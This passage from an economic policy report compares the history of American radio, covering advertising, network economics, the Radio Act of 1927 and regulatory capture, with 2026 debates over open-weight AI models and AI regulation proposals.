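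Advertising was unpopular too. Hoover had warned in 1922 against letting radio be "drowned in advertising chatter". AT&T had used the patent agreements to stop General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA from selling airtime, and the three companies' losses grew as their programmes became more ambitious. But in 1925 a committee of the three concluded that they could not keep broadcasting without advertising.

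Advertising won largely because stations could keep companies that didn't pay off the air, but couldn't stop listeners who didn't pay from hearing the programmes. Selling airtime also needed no tax or collector, and a station could begin as soon as it found a customer. Most sponsors kept their messages short, and many just had the announcer name them before and after the music. By September 1926 the leading stations reportedly filled 80 percent of their schedules with paid programmes. More than 600 applicants were waiting for licences, and Lescarboura remarked that nobody had ever heard of a waiting list for a philanthropic service. The Federal Radio Commission later concluded that only advertising could support the high-power clear-channel stations, according to the Benton Institute.

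### One programme on five stations or fifty

Advertising alone would not have produced two dominant companies, since hundreds of stations could sell airtime. The networks' advantage came from sharing the cost of a programme. An orchestra costs the same whether its music goes to one city or to fifty. If the performers cost *F* and each station's airtime costs *a*, a sponsor that uses *n* stations pays, for each one:

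$$\text{cost per station} = \frac{F}{n} + a$$

In 1926 AT&T's network charged $4,080 for an evening hour on 17 stations, an average of $240 per station, not including the performers.

| Stations | Performers | Airtime | Total | Cost per station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $3,000 | $1,200 | $4,200 | $840 |
| 17 | $3,000 | $4,080 | $7,080 | $416 |
| 50 | $3,000 | $12,000 | $15,000 | $300 |

A sponsor willing to pay $840 per station could spend $30,000 on performers with fifty stations, but only $3,000 with five. Large networks could therefore offer much better programmes at the same cost per station. Airtime did cost more on a network. Lescarboura found a Buffalo station that charged $120 an hour for a local programme and $200 for a network one, but that difference was small next to the saving on performers. He also saw listeners neglecting the smaller stations, whose amateur musicians now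 competed with famous professionals.

The business was risky at first. The company that became CBS began in September 1927 by buying ten hours a week from each of 16 stations at $50 an hour. It owed them $8,000 a week whether or not it found sponsors, and it lost so much that it replaced the contract in December. NBC lost $464,385 in its first 14 months. Its airtime sales then rose from $7.3 million in 1928 to $23.5 million in 1934, and it made a profit every year, even in the Depression.

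The networks needed little equipment to do this. According to the Federal Communications Commission, NBC and CBS owned $9.3 million of physical broadcasting property in 1938 and earned about the same amount that year. They kept 73 percent of the money from network airtime and paid the other 27 percent to 253 affiliated stations.

They also used contracts to protect their position. From 1929 CBS had an option on all of an affiliate's time for sponsored programmes, so a rival network could never be sure of airtime on that station. From 1936 both companies' contracts bound stations for five years but the companies for only one.

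### Why developers publish weights

Training a model is a fixed cost, like hiring an orchestra for a broadcast. A developer that publishes the weights cannot charge everyone who uses them, so most publishers have some other reason for releasing them, as early station owners had for broadcasting.

| Publisher | What it probably gains | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Customers for its cloud service, which hosts its Qwen models | Keeps some of its largest models closed |
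| DeepSeek | Reputation and recruits | Still publishes its main models |
| Nvidia | Demand for its chips | Has published more, including training data |
| Meta | Outside improvements to models it uses in its own products, and pressure on rivals that sell access | Released Muse Spark in 2026 without weights |
| OpenAI | Goodwill, and users who must run models on their own machines | Published gpt-oss in 2025, but keeps its best models closed |
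| Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit | Research that others can check and repeat | Publishes data and code as well as weights |

Nvidia's position is the closest to RCA's, but it is stronger. Suppose a free model costs $100 million to develop and leads the world's AI users to spend an extra $400 million on chips. If chip makers keep 60 cents of each dollar as profit, a company with 66 percent of the market, about Nvidia's share at the end of 2025, would earn an extra $158 million before paying for the model, while one with 5 percent would earn $12 million. The company would recover the cost of the model only if its share were above about 42 percent. With RCA's share of about 30 percent, it would lose money. People who use AI more also need more chips, whereas a family that listened to the radio more did not need a second set.

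Meta had weaker reasons to release its models openly. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in 2024 that Meta could afford to publish Llama because selling access to models was not its business. Two years later, Meta kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private. It thus resembles a department store that closed its radio station after deciding the station no longer helped sales. Closing a station ended its broadcasts at once, whereas Llama still runs on thousands of machines, though it is slowly falling behind newer models.

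OpenAI moved slightly the other way with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that American releases of this kind are voluntary and come one at a time, so developers cannot plan around the next one, and that this is a chief reason they choose Chinese models. It also argues that the leading laboratories refuse to publish even their older models because they fear distillation.

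Governments may have their own reasons to support open models. China's State Council called for support for open-source AI in August 2025, a month after the White House encouraged American open models in its AI Action Plan. Grogan (2026) points out in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government with its own copy of the weights doesn't depend on the developer's policies or survival. Government support can end suddenly if officials change their minds, and China was reportedly considering limits on exports of its best models in 2026.

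Advertising paid for free radio broadcasts, but it does not work for downloaded weights. Users can remove the advertisements by changing the model or the software around it, and the developer can't count how many people saw them. A company that runs the model itself can keep the advertisements in place and count their viewers, and in early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in the cheaper versions of ChatGPT. If advertising becomes an important source of income for AI, it will favour free chatbots over free weights.

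### When openness costs a developer its customers

A developer can also earn money from a partly open model by charging for access. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how open such a developer would choose to be. Its mathematical model, revised in November 2026, has two periods and three companies. An established developer sets a high or low fee and a level of openness, η, which measures how much published information, tools and rights help others adapt its AI model. A second company, the deployer, builds an application on that AI model. In the second period, a new developer offers a rival of the same quality at the low fee.

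The deployer chooses how much effort, *Q*, to put into its application, and people use the application in proportion. If each unit of use brings in θ and costs a fee of *w*, and *c* measures how hard adaptation is, the best effort in the first period is:

$$Q_1 = \frac{(1+\eta)(\theta - w)}{2c}$$

More openness and a lower fee therefore both lead to a better application. When the rival arrives, the deployer compares two savings. Its experience with the first model makes that model cheaper to keep adapting, by a factor of 1 + *k*Q₁, where *k* is the strength of this learning. But the first developer's published tools also make the rival's model cheaper to adapt, by a factor of 1 + η. At equal fees, the deployer stays if:

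$$kQ_1 \ge \eta$$

The developer has three sensible strategies, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. The table applies their formulas to their illustrative values (θ = 5, *c* = 1, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5).

| Strategy | Strength of learning, *k* | First fee | Openness | Effect on total welfare of requiring full openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest: earn now and lose the deployer later | Up to 0.19 | 2.5 | 1.5 | None |
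| Defend: keep the deployer by restricting openness | 0.19 to 0.24 | 2.5 | 0.32 to 0.42 | Rises to at least 2.5 times its level |
| Dominate: keep the deployer with a low fee | 0.24 to 0.27 | 0.5 | 1.14 to 1.5 | From an 18 percent gain to a 9 percent loss |

Welfare here means the profits of all three companies plus the benefit to the application's users. The loss at the bottom right is what Xu and colleagues call the openness trap. A developer that uses Dominate charges little because it expects to keep the deployer. If the government requires full openness, the developer can no longer keep the deployer, so it raises the fee to earn what it can in the first period. The deployer then puts less effort into its application, and the resulting harm can outweigh the benefit of letting the deployer switch more easily later.

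With these values, the trap appears only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top 4 percent of the range the model covers. Below that, requiring full openness either changes nothing or helps, sometimes a great deal. The values are illustrative, so they don't show how common the trap would be in practice. The trap can also disappear if some of the deployer's experience carries over to the rival's model.

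For open weights, the economic model's assumptions matter more than its numbers. The developer earns money only from fees, so the analysis leaves out Nvidia's chip sales and DeepSeek's reputation. The developer also controls both what it publishes and the price of access. Xu and colleagues give Alibaba's sale of access to Qwen as an example, but anyone can host Qwen's published weights, so customers could buy access elsewhere if Alibaba raised its fee sharply. The analysis therefore fits a company that opens its tools and documentation but keeps its weights private better than one that publishes everything.

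For that kind of company, it predicts that openness will fall when customers' experience becomes just valuable enough to keep them, and rise again when that experience becomes more valuable still. A developer's retreat from openness may therefore be temporary. If the government pays part of the deployer's fees, a developer that would have used Dominate may switch to Defend and raise its fee by more than the subsidy.

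### Whether models become a utility

Grogan expects no company to defend a position like this for long. He argues that large-scale training gives no lasting advantage, because the data are mostly public, the methods are published, and open models have caught up with closed ones. Companies would then compete to run models cheaply, as utilities do, and the profits would go to those that build applications. He also argues that high training costs persisted because they suited investors. Amazon, for example, invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which spent heavily on Amazon's cloud. By February 2026 the stake was reportedly worth $60.6 billion.

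Part of this has happened. The Manhattan Institute finds that competition among companies hosting open-weight models pushes prices towards the cost of computing. But Grogan overstates how far open models have caught up, since the best were still months behind the frontier in 2026. He also relies on DeepSeek's reported training cost of under $6 million, which covered only the final training run of the model R1 was built on. The financing collapse he expected has not happened, and revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic grew fast in 2026. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of the year, including research and training, was about 55 percent of its revenue, which leaves far more than a utility with many equal competitors would expect to keep.

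Today's market looks more like a cheap, competitive trade in open models below a small group of expensive closed ones. The cheap part depends on someone being willing to train the next open model. If competition pushes the price of hosting down to the cost of computing, the hosts have nothing left to pay the developer. Early radio, with its many competing set makers, had the same problem until advertisers began to pay for broadcasts.

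Grogan's argument implies that governments might pay for free models, because they want models that nobody can take away from them. The Manhattan Institute proposes an arrangement that would cost taxpayers little. The leading American laboratories want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. To get it, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after the models passed independent risk tests. Developers could then plan around American releases as they now do around Chinese ones. The laboratories would presumably try to choose models too old to compete with the ones they sell, so the value of the arrangement would depend on who set the schedule.

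## How far incumbents write the rules

Hoover said in 1924 that the radio industry unanimously wanted regulation. The economist George Stigler offered a general explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually seek out the rules that govern them and profit from them. Most earlier writers had assumed that governments regulate to protect the public, though sometimes badly.

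In Stigler's account, a government can subsidise firms, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices, none of which a firm can do for itself. An organised industry can offer politicians votes and money in return. Customers rarely organise, because each of them loses so little. Suppose a rule closes an industry of 600 firms to newcomers, and each year it earns every firm an extra $10,000 and costs each of 20 million customers 30 cents. Every firm has a reason to lobby for the rule, but 30 cents is too little to make opposing it worth a customer's time.

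In economics, regulatory capture is regulation that serves the regulated firms because they shaped it or because the regulator depends on them. It doesn't require bribery or bad faith. A rule can serve both incumbents and the public, as the rules that ended the whistles on rural radios did, so incumbents' gains from a rule do not prove capture.

### What broadcasters asked Hoover for

Between 1922 and 1925 Hoover held four conferences in Washington at which the industry recommended how his department should run the airwaves. The law gave him little power over stations, so he depended on the delegates' agreement.

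By November 1925, delegates to the Fourth National Radio Conference wanted Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover to issue no more broadcasting licences, stop dividing airtime among more stations, and leave the distribution of channels unchanged. They voted down a proposal to widen the broadcast band by about half, by raising its upper limit from 1,500 to 2,000 kilocycles. The National Association of Broadcasters, which station owners had founded in 1923 to resist royalty demands from the composers' society, wanted any law to base licences on the needs of the public, with consideration for existing stations.

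Hazlett (1990), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, treats these resolutions as the incumbents' programme, and the Federal Radio Commission carried out much of it. On 5 April 1927, three weeks after it first met, the commission declined to widen the band, citing the "manifest inconvenience to the listening public", whose existing receivers could not tune to the new frequencies. Hazlett finds this reason absurd, because a listener with an old set would still have heard the stations that stayed on the old band, with less interference if others had moved to the new frequencies. He estimates that broadcasting used less than 5 percent of the frequencies then technically available to it.

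The industry was less united than the resolutions suggest. RCA sold receivers, and a wider band would have led millions of people to buy new ones. A magazine that opposed the wider band blamed "selfish set manufacturers" for wanting it.

### The dispute over the Radio Act of 1927

Coase thought Congress had licensed radio because nobody had seriously considered using prices instead. Hazlett replies that legislators understood property rights in frequencies and rejected them out of self-interest. Moss and Fein agree that legislators understood the choice, but they don't think self-interest explains it.

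**There is good evidence that legislators knew broadcasting channels were being bought and sold.** In early 1926 Stephen Davis, the Commerce Department's solicitor, told senators that the department let whoever bought a station take over its licence. The Chicago Tribune had bought a station for $50,000 in 1924. When the Chicago Federation of Labor applied for a free licence, the department answered that no frequency was left, and a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union testified that buying a station would cost the federation $250,000. RCA paid AT&T $1 million for station WEAF, $800,000 of it for the right to the channel.

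**Courts were already creating rights by first use.** The main evidence is *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*, an Illinois county court case. In September 1926, after Hoover had stopped enforcing wavelengths, another Chicago station moved to a frequency close to the 990 kilocycles used by the Tribune's station, WGN. The newcomer did not deny that deliberate interference would be wrong, but argued that 40 kilocycles was enough separation and blamed the remaining noise on listeners' cheap receivers.

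Judge Francis Wilson had no radio law to apply, so he reasoned from older cases, which held that a shop that builds up trade under a name can stop a rival from using it, and that the first person to draw water from a stream may acquire a right to keep doing so. WGN had spent money and time teaching the public where to find it on the dial, and Wilson concluded that "priority of time creates a superiority in right". In November he kept in place an order that the newcomer stay at least 50 kilocycles away. The Radio Commission adopted the same separation for stations in the same city the next year, so his rule was at least workable.

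It was also only a temporary order from one local court. Davis thought a higher court would have to follow it before it protected anyone else. Nobody found out whether other states would have agreed, or how they would have treated signals that crossed their borders.

**Congress acted to stop the courts from recognising private claims to wavelengths.** Within weeks of the ruling, both houses passed the resolution that made licence holders give up any claim to own a wavelength. Representative Wallace White, who had sponsored the House bill, later explained that without legislation the courts would have gone on deciding that the first user of a wavelength had the better right to it. White came close to admitting that this was the motive, though he also cited the need to reduce interference.

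But the push for a radio law began before *Oak Leaves*. By Hazlett's own count, three licensing bills had passed one house of Congress since 1923 and then died. In January 1926, ten months before the ruling, Senator Robert Howell was promoting a bill to force anyone who claimed to own a frequency to say so. Moss and Fein cite the economist Charlotte Twight, who argues that Congress was moving towards a law months before the judge ruled. The case probably explains why Congress hurried in December 1926 better than it explains why Congress chose licensing.

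The conference resolutions show that incumbents wanted to keep newcomers out, but it is less clear that they wanted licences above all. Once *Oak Leaves* offered them outright ownership, a public-interest test became less attractive, and Hoover recalled that many "radio men" were insisting on permanent private rights. The major broadcasters and their association also backed White's bill, which left licensing with Hoover's department. The Senate's version, with an independent commission, largely prevailed with support from educational stations and Hoover's opponents.

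The incumbents did better after the Act passed than while it was being drafted. Hoover influenced the choice of the first commissioners, and his department paid some of their expenses. The commission's criteria for assigning channels then favoured wealthy, established stations. A free licence protected from new competition was worth nearly as much to broadcasters as owning the channel, and licensing served politicians better than ownership would have, because a station that must renew its licence has to care what officials think of it. Hazlett regards this exchange as the purpose of the Act.

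**Legislators feared concentrated control of speech.** Moss and Fein base their reply on what was said in Congress. At hearings in 1924, a group of independent stations warned that a radio monopoly could decide which religion, candidate and brand of soap people heard about. Senator James Couzens of Michigan asked Davis whether one buyer could take over the whole Chicago district by buying its stations. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas predicted that a few station owners would hold American politics at their mercy, and later opposed the House bill because he thought it too weak against monopoly.

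Clauses that constrained companies are better evidence than speeches of how far incumbents wrote the rules. The clause that threatened monopolists' licences made RCA more careful with its patents. Another clause, aimed at AT&T, barred companies from combining radio and wire services to reduce competition. But AT&T had left broadcasting a few months earlier, so by 1927 the clause had little effect on it.

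The Act also kept foreigners from holding licences and limited their voting shares in broadcasting companies to a fifth. Moss and Fein argue that this does not fit Hazlett's theory, because an owner who wants to sell benefits from more possible buyers. But the clause fits either explanation, since it also protects owners who want to stay in business from foreign rivals.

### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

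The outcome alone can't settle whether Hazlett or Moss and Fein are right. Moss and Fein concede that the commission favoured the networks, but point out that it would have done the same if officials simply thought bland commercial stations were the least likely to tyrannise listeners. Private letters between legislators and broadcasters would help, as would comparing successive drafts of the bill with the conference resolutions. If wording passed from the resolutions into the law and the sponsors privately explained it as a favour, Hazlett would be right. If the sponsors described monopoly in private letters to each other as they did in public, that would favour Moss and Fein.

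Decisions on which the two motives conflict also help to tell them apart. A wider band would have lowered the value of every existing licence and made it harder for a few owners to dominate, so legislators who feared concentration should have wanted one. Congress left the matter to the commission and did not object when the commission refused to widen the band. This supports Hazlett, although many legislators may have believed what they heard about listeners' sets.

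The regulator's later conduct supports the other side. In 1941 the Federal Communications Commission issued rules against the networks' restrictive contracts without waiting for a court to find that the networks had broken antitrust law. The rules also led NBC to sell one of its two networks. A regulator wholly controlled by the networks would not have done this, though the regulator took fourteen years to act.

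### The vote on a quarter of the channels

In May 1934 the Senate voted on an amendment that would have hurt the networks and spread control of radio. It would have changed the bill that created the Federal Communications Commission by cancelling all broadcasting licences within 90 days and reserving a quarter of all radio facilities for educational, religious, farm, labour and other nonprofit groups, whose stations then had about 2 percent of airtime. John Harney proposed the idea. He was the superior of the Paulist Fathers, a Catholic order whose New York station had lost most of its airtime. Senators Robert Wagner, a Democrat, and Henry Hatfield, a Republican, offered the amendment.

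The National Association of Broadcasters campaigned against the amendment, and the Senate defeated it by 42 votes to 23. Congress instead told the new commission to study the idea. After long hearings in the autumn, the commission advised against it in January 1935, arguing that educators could use time on commercial stations.

The historian Robert McChesney, in *Telecommunications, Mass Media, and Democracy* (1993), treats this as the decisive defeat of an organised movement against commercial radio. He argues that the industry had better access to Congress and that most of the public never heard there was a choice to make, so Americans did not simply choose the networks. He also criticises the reformers, who were poor and divided, and some of whom preferred to cooperate with the networks.

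Opponents of the amendment had arguments that did not depend on the networks' interests. Cancelling more than 500 licences at once would have been disruptive. The amendment also let nonprofit stations sell enough airtime to cover their costs, so critics asked whether listeners would get anything but more advertising. A senator could have voted no for either reason. Clarence Dill, who wrote the Senate's 1926 radio bill and was sympathetic to educational stations at the time, was among the opponents. The vote is still awkward for Moss and Fein, because a Senate supposedly worried about concentrated control rejected a direct remedy for it by nearly two to one.

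Hazlett, by contrast, argues that the nonprofit groups had supported licensing because they expected to do better before a commission than in an auction, and that their advocates were good at testifying at hearings. Once licensing began, the commission treated most of their stations badly. Groups that ask for official discretion need to be confident they will have influence over the officials.

### What AI companies asked for in 2026

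AI companies publish their proposals, which makes their lobbying easier to follow than the broadcasters' was. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Independent testers would check powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, but only over these dangers and with protections against political favouritism.

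Under the company's accompanying framework, this would cover developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). The dollar figures would rise with inflation (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared the two plans and found that the evaluator in OpenAI's could not block a release. The two largest start-ups therefore disagreed about whether a regulator should be able to block releases, the most important power it could have.

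Two days after Amodei's essay, the Commerce Department effectively blocked Anthropic's best models with its export letter of 12 June, without the independent test or safeguards he had asked for. Anthropic did not yet have a friendly regulator, if it had hoped for one.

Anthropic also lobbies the states and supported California's SB 53. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, told WIRED that self-reporting was no longer enough for the most powerful systems, and that it was hard to imagine a start-up meeting the revenue threshold. WIRED's reporter replied that competing at the frontier now takes billions of dollars, so a few promising start-ups could meet the thresholds soon.

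In September Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed slowing the most advanced AI development. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Politicians did not rush to adopt the proposal. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside his company when he appealed to Congress again.

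### The open-weights letter and its late signatures

On the other side, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter on 24 July, while officials were considering sanctions on Chinese developers, asking policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open weights. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argued that open models strengthen competition, give customers control and let outsiders find flaws. The signatories accepted that nobody can recall published weights, but wanted the law to deal with misuse and unlawful copying rather than impose general bans on open weights or distillation.

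Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among those 25, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not. Constantin (2026) remarked in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that these three had the most to gain from a crackdown. The list then grew quickly.

| Date | Signatories | Who had joined or was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July, first version | 25 | OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic missing |
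| 24 July, later count | 32 | OpenAI joined |
| 26 July | 50 | Google joined; Amazon and Anthropic missing |
| 2 August | 235 | Amazon joined |
| Final list | More than 270 | Anthropic and Apple missing |

The counts come from Constantin; Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026); IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026); Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026); and Microsoft, which has closed the list.

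Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) attributes the late signatures of OpenAI and Google to embarrassment after coverage focused on their absence. Amazon's signature is harder to explain. IT之家 had relayed Forbes' explanation that Amazon was staying away because it was Anthropic's largest investor, but Amazon also rents out the machines people run open models on, and it signed within the week. The letter obliges nobody to publish a model, so a signature is weak evidence of what a company would do if openness became expensive.

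Amodei answered the critics at the end of July, in the Anthropic statement that also defended chip controls. He opposed a ban on open weights, because keeping American companies from using Chinese models would not stop a hostile army or a criminal from using them. He wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for the less capable models of start-ups and universities. He agreed with the signatories about competition, but doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, a capable model might help someone make a virus quickly, while a vaccine would still take years to produce and distribute.

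### The charge of self-interest

Critics doubt that Anthropic can be neutral about any of this. In the rest of his Techdirt headline, Mike Masnick wrote that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". Limits on chips and distillation would both slow the Chinese laboratories that publish most of the strong open models, and Anthropic has never released open weights. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but not rules written by Anthropic and OpenAI.

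This has some merit, because a slowdown that applied equally to every leading laboratory would tend to preserve their ranking. The broadcasters of 1925 similarly wanted to preserve the distribution of channels. But we can't infer a rule's effects from the motive behind it, and Amodei's reply is about effects.

Amodei argued on X to the investor Gavin Baker, whose firm, Atreides Management, signed the open-weights letter, that rules binding only frontier companies slow the leaders and help everyone behind them, including publishers of open weights. He wrote that California's law completely exempts companies below a threshold of revenue or training cost. This slightly overstates the exemption, since a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must send the state some reports however little it earns, but it is right about ordinary start-ups and universities.

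Whether a frontier-only rule helps open developers depends on how they work. The table shows the gap between the frontier release and the open release in four cases, assuming that open models are four months behind and that testing delays a release by two months.

| | Open model exempt from testing | Open model tested too |
|---|---|---|
| Open developer works independently | 2 months | 4 months |
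| Open developer must wait to learn from the released model | 4 months | 6 months |

Amodei's argument holds in the top left corner. A developer that depends on distillation gains nothing from the delay, because it can't start copying until the model is released. The best open models are also close enough to the frontier that his proposal might require them to pass the tests. In the bottom right corner, the rule leaves open developers further behind than they would be without it.

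The direct cost of compliance matters less to the largest developers. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that would be 4 percent of revenue for a developer that earned $500 million and less than 0.1 percent for one that earned $30 billion, slightly less than Anthropic would earn this year at the rate of its first six months. Developers just above the threshold would pay the largest share of their revenue, and they are the ones most likely to challenge the leaders.

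Amodei also argues that AI concentrates power for reasons unrelated to regulation. More computing power makes better models, so companies with the most chips pull ahead regardless of the law. In his view, open weights only move some of the power to whoever owns the hardware. The ownership figures support him, since five companies own most of the world's AI computing power and no licensing law gave it to them. Rules could still make matters worse. If few companies can afford to compete, a rule that discourages one or two of them does more harm than it would in a crowded industry.

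### Opponents of rules have interests too

Stigler's theory also applies to firms that want no rules, or different ones. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that how a company makes money helps predict its position. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026) adds that Nvidia, which gains chip sales from free models, plans to spend $26 billion on them over five years. It also reports that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest shareholder, rents out machines for open models too. Venture capital firms want cheap models because few of the start-ups they fund could train their own. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator signed the letter, as did the American Innovators Network, a lobby group they had founded.

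Besides asking to be left alone, the signatories wanted the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and to invest in shared data and tools. These would be subsidies, the first favour on Stigler's list, and much of the money would go to companies that make or rent out chips. Restrictions on Chinese models would benefit developers of closed models by holding back a substitute. Nearly everyone in the argument stands to gain or lose, so one company's self-interest can't settle it.

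### Four tests of capture

Regulatory capture is easier to judge from a rule than from its supporters. The table compares one old case and four current ones by who drafted the rule, who pays its fixed cost, who is exempt, and whether fewer firms entered afterwards.

| Rule or proposal | Who drafted it | Who bears the fixed cost | Who is exempt | Entry afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Act and the commission's orders, 1927–1928 | Congress and the commission, after the industry's conferences | Every station, with small ones hit hardest | Amateurs, who could not broadcast | New licences nearly stopped |
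| California's SB 53 | State legislators, with Anthropic's support | Mostly frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers below 10²⁶ operations | Too early to tell |
| Anthropic's testing proposal | Anthropic | Large developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Most start-ups and universities | Not law |
| Export letter of June 2026 | Commerce Department | Anthropic | Every other developer | Lifted after 18 days |
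| Senate clause on Chinese models | Senators | Defence contractors that use them | American developers whose models owe nothing to the banned ones | Not yet law |

Whether incumbents help draft the rules is the weakest of the four tests, because companies often know most about how their products fail. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state AI bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. That could mean the industry wrote the rules, or that legislators chose measures they knew were workable. It would be a stronger warning sign if companies also ran the regulator. The law firm King & Spalding notes reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent has discussed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Amodei has supported a similar idea from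 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

Costs and exemptions are more informative. By these measures, the laws and proposals on testing look unlike the orders of 1928, which were hardest on the smallest stations. The Senate clause looks more like those orders, since it would close part of a market to particular suppliers but not to their American rivals. Anthropic's proposal could come to resemble the 1928 orders if its computing threshold stayed at 10²⁵ operations while training costs fell, because each year smaller companies could reach it. Indexing the revenue threshold to inflation does not prevent this.

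A fall in entry is the best evidence that incumbents influenced the rules, but only when there is something to compare it with. Many radio stations were already closing before 1927, so a count of closures would include losses the commission did not cause. The number of new licences is more revealing, as is the fact that educational stations declined much more steeply than the industry as a whole.

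Researchers could do the same for SB 53. Each year, they could count the developers inside and outside the law's reach that train their first model above 10²⁶ operations, and look for companies that stop just below that threshold. The comparison will need several years of data because the law is less than a year old and covers so few developers that one company's decision could change the result.

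## Whether radio's path was the rule or one case among many

So far this report has compared AI with one industry in one country. If most industries that begin open end up like radio, its history is a reason to expect the same of AI, even where the causes differ, but if radio was unusual, its history supports much weaker predictions. The best-known argument that radio was typical comes from Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University.

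### Tim Wu's Cycle

In *The Master Switch* (2010), Wu told the histories of American telephones, broadcasting, films and computers as repetitions of one pattern, which he named the Cycle. Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo summarise its stages in *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?* (2011). A new medium starts open, and people expect it to improve society. Customers then grow tired of poor quality, and older companies fear for their revenue. A mogul, often with government help, takes control and brings order to the industry, leading to a golden age of good service from one company or a cartel. The industry stays closed until another invention opens it and the Cycle starts again. In the radio chapters, the mogul is RCA's David Sarnoff.

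In *The end of Internet history?*, his reply to a critic in Fortune magazine, Wu (2010) explained the causes most plainly, naming three economic forces. Network effects make a service more valuable as more people join it, so users gather in one place. Economies of scale favour the largest producer. High initial costs and low costs for each extra customer, which had also favoured the radio networks, make a search engine expensive to start and cheap to keep running. Wu also cited human nature, since people who gain power usually try to keep it. He claimed only that these forces had not gone away, not that the internet was bound to close.

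### Objections from history

Wu's first example is the telephone. After Bell's early patents expired in 1894, independent companies served the towns and farms that Bell had neglected, and by 1907 they had 3.1 million telephones to Bell's 3.0 million. Wu attributes Bell's return to monopoly mainly to its president, Theodore Vail, who bought the independents out with J. P. Morgan's backing. Decherney and his co-authors give a different account, in which the independents still had 45 percent of the country's telephones in 1913, when Bell made a promise to the antitrust authorities about its purchases. Bell then bought far fewer lines until 1917. By then nearly everyone who wanted a telephone had one, and many independents wanted to sell rather than fight Bell for its customers.

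The government completed the telephone industry's consolidation while it ran the system from August 1918 to the end of July 1919. Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who was in charge, thought competing systems wasteful. He told companies to keep merging and approved 34 consolidations. The industry did close, so this history weakens Wu's explanation of why industries close more than his claim that they do.

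A bigger problem is that Wu's definitions shift. In 1907 an open telephone industry was one in which rivals could build their own networks. When the courts broke up AT&T in the 1980s, each local company kept its monopoly, and "open" meant that sellers of equipment and long-distance calls could connect to it. In The American Prospect, the Princeton sociologist Paul Starr makes a similar complaint about Wu's account of film, which describes a "second closing" in the 1980s even though it brought no censorship like that of the 1930s. If "open" can mean any of these things, almost every industry will seem to open and close at some point.

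Critics also object that Wu gives Sarnoff too large a role. His account mentions CBS only in passing and omits the Mutual network. Advertisers had power too, because the networks often sold them blocks of time and let their agencies make the programmes. These objections weaken the case that one man ruled radio, but they do much less to weaken the case that the industry consolidated, because NBC and CBS together still made nearly all network sales.

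Mueller (2011), reviewing Wu's *The Master Switch*, found no systematic explanation of what drives the Cycle. A reader could conclude either that information industries have special economics or that governments made bad decisions at critical moments, and the two conclusions call for different policies. Mueller still accepted that such industries "routinely consolidate". Starr was more skeptical, noting that Wu's cases all come from the United States in the twentieth century, that book publishing does not fit, and that the changes follow no regular timetable.

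Other economists have predicted nearly the reverse of the Cycle. Wu judges how closed an industry is largely by vertical integration, in which one company owns several layers. George Stigler argued in 1951 that young industries are integrated because nobody yet sells the parts they need, and that specialist suppliers appear as the market grows and disappear when it declines. American cable television followed the first half of this path, with cable operators owning half of all cable channels in 1990 and 6 percent in 2009. Stigler's theory fits early radio too, since stations had to make their own programmes until networks could supply them.

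### Whether digital abundance ended the pattern

The critic Wu answered in Fortune was the journalist Scott Woolley. In *The puzzling pessimism of Tim Wu*, Woolley (2010) argued that the Cycle belonged to an age when communications capacity was scarce and its owners were powerful, and that it had ended because digital technology had made capacity abundant.

His best evidence was long-distance calling. A 1996 law let SBC and Verizon, two descendants of the old Bell company, enter that business. By 2000 they had won about 5 percent of a $109 billion market, and over the next decade the market lost half its revenue as people turned to mobile phones and internet calls. He also welcomed Apple's app store and Google's Android system, which had ended the telephone companies' control over what people could install on their phones.

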